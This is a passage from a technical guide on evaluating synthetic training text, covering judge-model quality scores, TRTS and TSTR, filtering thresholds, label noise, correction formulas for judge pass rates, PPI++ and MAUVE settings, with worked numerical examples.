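Judge models may be more useful for discarding bad texts than for comparing datasets. However, when Banayeeanzade and colleagues filtered their film reviews, the average quality score rose only from 5.9 to 6.2, and the small gains in TSTR and MAUVE were within the variation between runs. They treat the filter as optional.

Cornelius and Rinaldi tested stricter filters on short medical notes written by five small language models. A somewhat larger model, Qwen3 14B, rated each note from 1 to 5, and the researchers then trained models on notes that scored at least 3, at least 4, or exactly 5. Keeping only the top-scoring notes helped models find names and dates in other collections, but made almost no difference for addresses and contact details.

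After training on 20,000 synthetic notes, the models scored 0.997 out of 1 for finding addresses in other synthetic notes but only 0.027 in real hospital notes. The synthetic addresses were evidently very unlike the real ones. Filtering out the worst-written notes can't fix this, because it doesn't add the kinds of address that were missing.

Judge models are better at identifying the worst texts than at ranking the good ones. They are good at recognising garbled text, which is of little use for training a classifier. They are less reliable on readable texts, and the differences they do detect may not matter for training. A strict filter can also remove the text that most resembles the real corpus.

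In an invented example, a generator produces some garbled reviews with a quality score of 2, some rough but believable ones that average 5.5, and many polished ones that average 8.5.

| Filter | Garbled | Rough | Polished | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 70% | 7.4 |
| Keep reviews scoring 4 or more | 0% | 26% | 74% | 7.7 |
| Keep reviews scoring 7 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.5 |

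The mild filter removes only the garbled text and is almost certainly an improvement. The strict filter raises the average score further, but it also removes every rough review, and many real reviews are rough. Real IMDb reviews average 6.7, so a filter that keeps scores of 7 and above would discard many of them too.

The strictest filter helped with names and dates, so a high threshold isn't always harmful. Names and dates follow fairly regular patterns, so removing the less polished notes from a dataset may lose little that matters. With film reviews, the messy cases are a large part of what makes the task hard.

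Repeated filtering can also strengthen the judge model's biases. Cornelius and Rinaldi generated their notes in 30 rounds and put ten highly rated notes into the prompt for each new round, so biases in one round's ratings could carry into the next. They limited how often any one name or address could appear, which prevents the crudest repetition but not a gradual drift in style.

### Harder examples and wrong labels

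If plain examples make poor training data, harder ones might work better, and there is good evidence for this with human-written text. In the study that introduced data maps, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous third of the WinoGrande common-sense questions. It did almost as well as a model trained on the full set, and better on a related test from another source. When they used a much smaller ambiguous subset, training sometimes failed, but adding some easy examples fixed the problem. A model seems to need easy examples to learn the basic pattern and ambiguous ones to learn when that pattern doesn't apply.

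That result depended on careful labeling. A hard example in a synthetic dataset may be subtle, which helps training, or mislabeled, which hurts it.

Suppose the word "moving" appears in 20% of positive film reviews and 10% of negative ones. A classifier can use this 10-point difference as evidence of sentiment. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the word appears in 19% of the reviews labelled positive and 11% of those labelled negative, so the difference shrinks to 8 points. If 30% are wrong, the figures are 17% and 13%, and the difference is 4 points. The classifier then needs roughly six times as many examples to detect the pattern as reliably as it would with correct labels.

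Random errors in synthetic data make a classifier learn less from each example, but more data can make up for this. Systematic errors are worse because more data reinforces them. For example, if a generator writes a mixed review whenever the prompt asks for a negative one, and most mixed reviews on IMDb are positive, the classifier learns to label mixed reviews as negative and gets most of them wrong.

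TRTS can't distinguish subtle examples from wrong labels, because both lower the score. In the experiment by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, the most useful synthetic film reviews came from a base model with two real examples in its prompt, and they scored well below the baseline. AUG-PE's peer reviews, which were useless for training, scored at chance. Data that scores below the baseline can therefore still be excellent for training, but data that scores near chance almost never is.

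Only reading the disputed texts can show which examples are hard but correctly labelled, and therefore worth keeping.

Asking a model to make data harder doesn't reliably help. In one task, Kim and colleagues asked models to improve existing examples, for instance by making the questions more difficult or more educational. Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvements recovered 17.9% of the gap on average. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average was −4.1%, and for maths it was −21.8%, which means the trained model did worse than the base model with a few examples in its prompt. We can't tell from the experiment whether the questions became too hard or the answers became wrong.

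### Three uses of synthetic text

How informative each score is depends on what the synthetic text is for.

For training a classifier, TRTS is the more informative score, mainly because it can detect labels that carry no information, which a writing-quality rubric can't do. In the six-generator comparison, TRTS also tracked TSTR somewhat better than the quality score did, although neither tracked it well. Once both scores are reasonable, differences in coverage probably matter more than further gains in either score.

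**Instruction tuning.** A quality score predicts usefulness better when the text will train a model to write answers, because the model learns to imitate the text. A chatbot learns to write badly from badly written answers, whereas a classifier can still learn that "dull" is negative from a badly written film review. The rubric should cover whether the answer is correct and helpful as well as how smoothly it reads. TRTS has no direct equivalent because the examples don't belong to classes, but a program can check many answers to maths and coding problems.

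Evidence that judge scores predict usefulness for training can be partly circular. Kim and colleagues measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which judge models compare answers. If judge models give higher scores to long or polished answers, they will score training data with those traits highly, and also the model trained on it. The maths and coding results don't have this problem.

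Quality scores still don't measure coverage here, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much accuracy repetition can cost.

**Building a test set.** TRTS is most informative when the synthetic text will serve as a test set, because it then measures almost directly how far the test's results would be off. The TRTS score is the accuracy that a classifier trained on real text gets on the synthetic test, and the gap between that score and the real baseline is the test's error. For InvisibleInk's film reviews, that error is 8.8 points.

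A test that is too easy may still rank classifiers correctly, as it did for many of the image models that Odunlami and colleagues trained. But one classifier's TRTS score isn't enough to check this. The check requires several classifiers whose accuracy on real text is known, and a test hard enough for their scores to differ. On 2,000 reviews, accuracies of 99.5% and 99.2% mean 10 and 16 errors, a difference that could easily be chance.

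## How to use the two scores in an evaluation

Quality and TRTS scores take little work, so they belong at the start of an evaluation, before anyone trains a classifier on the synthetic text. They can show some of the ways a dataset differs from real text, but they can't show that it is a good substitute.

### Score real text first

The target on both measures is the score that real text gets. For the film reviews, the targets are a quality score of 6.7 and a TRTS score of 90.7%, not 10 and 100%.

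1. Set aside real reviews that neither the generator nor the classifier has seen.
2. Split them at random into two halves and score both. The difference between the halves shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance.
3. Score the synthetic reviews with the same judge model, prompt and classifier.
4. Subtract the real baseline from each score, and investigate any clear difference in either direction.

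With 2,000 real and 2,000 synthetic reviews, chance can produce a TRTS gap of about 1.8 points. If quality scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, chance can also produce a difference of about 0.1 in the average quality score. Samples this large will reveal many differences too small to matter, so it helps to score a second real collection too, such as reviews from another film site. If those reviews score 0.4 above the IMDb reviews, a synthetic set that scores 0.3 above IMDb is less worrying.

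A large difference is a reason to read the texts, but it is not a reason to discard them. The most useful synthetic film reviews in the six-generator comparison scored below real text on both measures.

### Compare distributions and classes

Two sets of reviews can have the same average quality score and very different texts. In this invented example, both averages are 6.7:

| Quality score | Real reviews | Synthetic reviews |
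|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 40% | 70% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |

The two columns would match only if half of the synthetic reviews had different scores. The synthetic set contains neither bad nor excellent writing, and the average score does not show this.

The equivalent for TRTS is a histogram of the probability the classifier gives each review's intended label. Some real reviews usually fall in the middle of the range. A synthetic set of unambiguous reviews with a few wrong labels has a large peak near 1, a small one near 0 and little in between, even if its TRTS score equals the baseline.

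Scores for each class can also reveal differences between real and synthetic text that cancel out in the overall score. Suppose the classifier gets 96% of real positive reviews and 85% of real negative ones right, but 99% and 82% on synthetic reviews. The overall score is 90.5% in both cases, but the synthetic positive reviews are too easy and some of the synthetic negative ones may be mislabeled.

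The same applies to any group that matters to the data's users. The toolkit from Ramesh and colleagues tests whether a model trained on synthetic clinical notes works equally well for patients of different races and genders. Scores for small groups call for caution, since a score near 90% on 100 texts has a margin of error of about 6 points.

### Correct the judge's pass rate

A judge model can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review expresses its intended sentiment. The share of reviews that pass is easy to report, but the judge's mistakes affect it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for these mistakes with a 1978 formula developed for medical screening tests.

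The formula needs two numbers, which come from a sample that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the judge model passes, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it fails. The observed pass rate combines the good texts that pass with the bad texts that pass by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

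true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of the synthetic reviews. The true share of good reviews is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or 72.7%. In a set of 1,000 reviews, the judge would pass 691 of the 727 good ones and 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

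This judge model overstates true rates below 88.9% and understates true rates above it. Above that point, the good texts it wrongly fails outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passes, because nearly all the texts are good.

### Measure the judge's errors separately on real and synthetic text

Lee and colleagues show that the judge model's error rates can be measured once and used for both real and synthetic text if the two sets differ only in their share of good texts. This fails if the judge makes different mistakes on each set, which a difference in polish could cause.

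Suppose 75% of the real reviews and 75% of the synthetic ones express their label. On synthetic reviews, the judge has the error rates above, so it passes 81.3% of them. On real reviews, it fails more of those that express their label, because they ramble, but it rarely passes those that don't. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, it passes 62.5% of the real reviews. The raw pass rate is therefore almost 19 points higher for the synthetic reviews, even though the two sets are equally good.

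Correcting the real pass rate with the error rates from the synthetic set gives (0.625 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55, or 40.9%, which widens the synthetic set's false lead to 34 points. Correcting each set with its own error rates gives 75% for both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this kind when judge models marked two small language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. That judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

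Other evidence suggests that real and synthetic text can differ in the same way. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested the same judge models on maths solutions by real students and by language models, and found a substantial gap between the two. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, the model that checked labels agreed with people better on short passages of real course feedback than on single sentences. It recognised genuine opinions better in longer texts, but accepted more invented ones when a text covered many parts of a course.

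### Intervals and prediction-powered inference

A corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² · s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² · s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate on n texts, t the corrected rate, s₀ the specificity measured on m₀ bad texts, and s₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ good ones. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (For small samples, they also adjust each estimate slightly.)

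Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels differently. It starts from the people's average on the labelled sample, then adjusts it using the judge's scores on the whole dataset. The version that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, is

estimate = people's average on the sample + λ · (judge's average on the whole set − judge's average on the sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge model's scores follow people's scores more closely, and when λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's scores. This method also works for scores from 1 to 10. Suppose people give 200 synthetic reviews an average score of 7.0, while the judge's average is 8.2 for the same reviews and 8.1 for the full set. If λ is 1, the estimate for the full set is 7.0 + (8.1 − 8.2), or 6.9.

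For the pass-rate example, suppose the judge model checks 2,000 synthetic reviews and people label a random 200, of which about 145 are good and 55 bad. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Typical estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone, uncorrected | 80.0% | ±1.8 points |
| Correction formula | 72.7% | ±8.6 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 72.7% | ±6.2 points |
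| PPI++ | 72.7% | ±5.0 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin but is wrong by 7.3 points. The correction formula is less precise here than using the human labels alone, and even an unlimited number of judge calls would only reduce its margin to about 8 points. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on chatbot comparisons and found that none made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

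PPI++ is therefore the better default for a single dataset, but it needs a newly labeled random sample from each new dataset. The correction formula can reuse old error rates as long as spot checks show that they still hold, which saves money when someone regenerates a dataset many times with small changes.

Neither method gives reliable estimates when the judge model is poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates with their intervals and, when the judge is poor, making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimate that looks best.

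At the course-review study's fair-pay rate of about $0.08 per decision, having three people label each of 200 real and 200 synthetic reviews would cost about $96. Judge calls cost far less. In the same study, using them to check the labels of all 10,000 reviews cost about $1.70.

### Cover what the two scores miss

**A diversity measure** is the easiest addition. Counting distinct three-word openings takes a few lines of code and no model, but the count depends on the size of the set, so the real sample has to be the same size as the synthetic one. The embedding-based scores from Wang and colleagues require a sample of real texts and an embedding for every text, which takes minutes to compute for a few thousand reviews. Multiplying their fidelity and diversity scores gives an overall measure of closeness to the real text. In the earlier example with four film genres, the result is 0.88 ×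 0.41 = 0.36, which is low mainly because of the diversity score.

**MAUVE** takes about the same amount of computing and gives one number for the distance between the distributions, but its settings can change that number a lot. MAUVE turns each distance d between the histograms into exp(−c · d), where c is a scaling factor that the evaluator chooses. A distance of 0.5 becomes 0.64 when c is 0.9 and 0.08 when c is 5. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used 5 for their published results. They report that their method's score would be nearly perfect with 0.9, which some earlier work used. The number of clusters also changes the score, and the usual advice is to use one for every ten synthetic texts.

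A MAUVE score should be reported with its settings and with a ceiling, the score of one real sample against another. Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, measured this ceiling on five specialised corpora and got between 0.86 and 0.99. Scoring a second real corpus also gives a useful comparison. Sentences from the synthetic course reviews scored 0.23 against real ones, compared with 0.63 for sentences from a different real corpus and a ceiling of 0.98. Removing course codes and teachers' names barely changed the synthetic score, so the difference was mostly in the writing.

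**A real-versus-synthetic detector** is a classifier or judge model that labels texts as real or synthetic. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Training a detector takes a single run and no sentiment labels, but the test texts must not appear in its training data.

The unit of text greatly affects accuracy. In the course-review study, the judge model was 93% accurate on whole reviews but only 60% accurate on single sentences, and it labeled 63% of the synthetic sentences as real. A simple vote among sentences can't explain the gap, because the majority of seven independent verdicts, each 60% accurate, is right only 71% of the time. Either the judge combined faint evidence better than a vote does, or whole reviews contain clues that single sentences lack. A detector given only single sentences could miss both the combined evidence and those clues.

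A detector is most useful when someone finds out which differences between synthetic and real text it relies on, because high accuracy alone doesn't show whether those differences matter. The generator of the course reviews had received a separate, randomly chosen opinion for each part of a course, so its reviews balanced praise and complaint more often than real students' reviews do. Giving each review an overall mood made models trained on the text better at judging sentiment in real feedback. The synthetic reviews also differed in which parts of a course appeared together, but fixing that had no effect on training.

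**A small TSTR (train on synthetic, test on real) run** is the most resource-intensive addition and the only direct test of usefulness. A few hundred labelled real texts are enough to reveal a serious problem. With 500 real test reviews, an accuracy near 85% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

An evaluation needs more than one classifier and more than one training run of each, because scores vary with both. Three runs of each of two classifiers would be a reasonable minimum. When the course-review study trained BERT five times on the same synthetic text, the F1 score on real feedback averaged 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.07. On a financial corpus, Sun, Zahid and colleagues trained three classifiers on synthetic text made without privacy noise. The best had an F1 score of 91.6, close to the 95.2 of the best one trained on real text, but the three averaged only 62.7,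 compared with 76.8 for real text.

If some labelled real text is available for training, it may be more useful to compare training on real text alone with training on real and synthetic text together. In the course-review study, training on synthetic reviews and then on 100 real ones worked about as well as training on 250 real ones. With about 2,000 real reviews, adding synthetic ones raised the F1 score only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.784.

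### When a score becomes the target

All of this assumes that nobody has chosen the synthetic text for its scores. People often generate ten reviews and keep the one that the judge model rates highest, or try twenty prompts and use the one that scores best. Choosing by quality score favours polished text. Choosing by TRTS, or discarding reviews that the classifier classifies with low confidence, favours text with an obvious label, because a grudging positive review is more likely to be misclassified than an enthusiastic one. In both cases, the score rises while the set loses the rough and mixed reviews needed to train a classifier.

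Selecting the highest-scoring prompt inflates its score even when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good, and chance moves each one's average quality score by about 0.1. The highest-scoring one will typically look about 0.19 better than it is. Scoring fresh text from that prompt removes this error.

Aiming for the scores that real text gets is safer than aiming for the maximum, but someone can game that target too. It's easy to pick synthetic reviews whose quality scores have the same histogram as those of real reviews, and these could still all share one template. A match is good evidence only on a measure that wasn't used to select the reviews.

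Some tuning is still sensible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that synthetic film reviews were repetitive at low temperatures. Raising the temperature brought the reviews closer to real text on several measures, until the writing began to lose coherence. Someone could reasonably use such measures to choose a temperature and reserve TSTR for the final report.

Filtering by whether a text matches its label is less risky than filtering by writing quality. In the course-review study, training on the half of the reviews that scored best on the label check gave a lower sentiment error on real feedback than training on a random half (0.356 against 0.411). Training on only the best quarter gave an error of 0.389, though that set was half the size of the other two.

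The judge model that selects the text should not also produce the reported score, because it has already removed text it would score low. The reported score should come from a different developer's judge model, and the reported baseline should use real reviews that nobody used for tuning. Both judge models can still be biased toward machine writing, so a sample of human ratings or a TSTR run should settle close decisions.

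### Score patterns and what to check next

The same pattern of scores can come from very different datasets. In the six-generator comparison, two sets of film reviews scored below real text on both measures, but a classifier trained on one got 87.4% of real reviews right and a classifier trained on the other got 54.2%. The patterns below are therefore guides to what to check next. "Level" means within the margin of error of the real baseline.

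| Quality | TRTS | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | Polished text with few mixed or borderline cases, often repetitive | Count the reviews that contain both praise and complaint, measure diversity, then run a small TSTR test |
| Above | Level | Polished text whose labels are about as clear as real ones, or plain examples and wrong labels that cancel out | Compare the histograms of classifier probabilities and read the reviews where the classifier and label disagree |
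| Above | Below | Fluent text that ignores its label, or formatting that the classifier has never seen; a score near chance suggests a fault in the set-up | Have people relabel a sample, check that the prompt included the label, and rerun TRTS without headings and bullet points |
| Level | Level | A good match, or a set that repeats itself or leaves out kinds of real text | Measure diversity and MAUVE, then run a small TSTR test |
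| Below | Above | Clumsy or unfinished text with obvious sentiment words | Compare lengths with real text, look for cut-off endings, and run a small TSTR test |
| Below | Level | Clear labels in rough writing, or a judge model that underrates this style | Have people rate real and synthetic samples without knowing which is which |
| Below | Below | Realistic, messy text that is hard to classify, or garbled text with wrong labels | Read 50 reviews beside their nearest real neighbours, relabel a sample, and run a small TSTR test |
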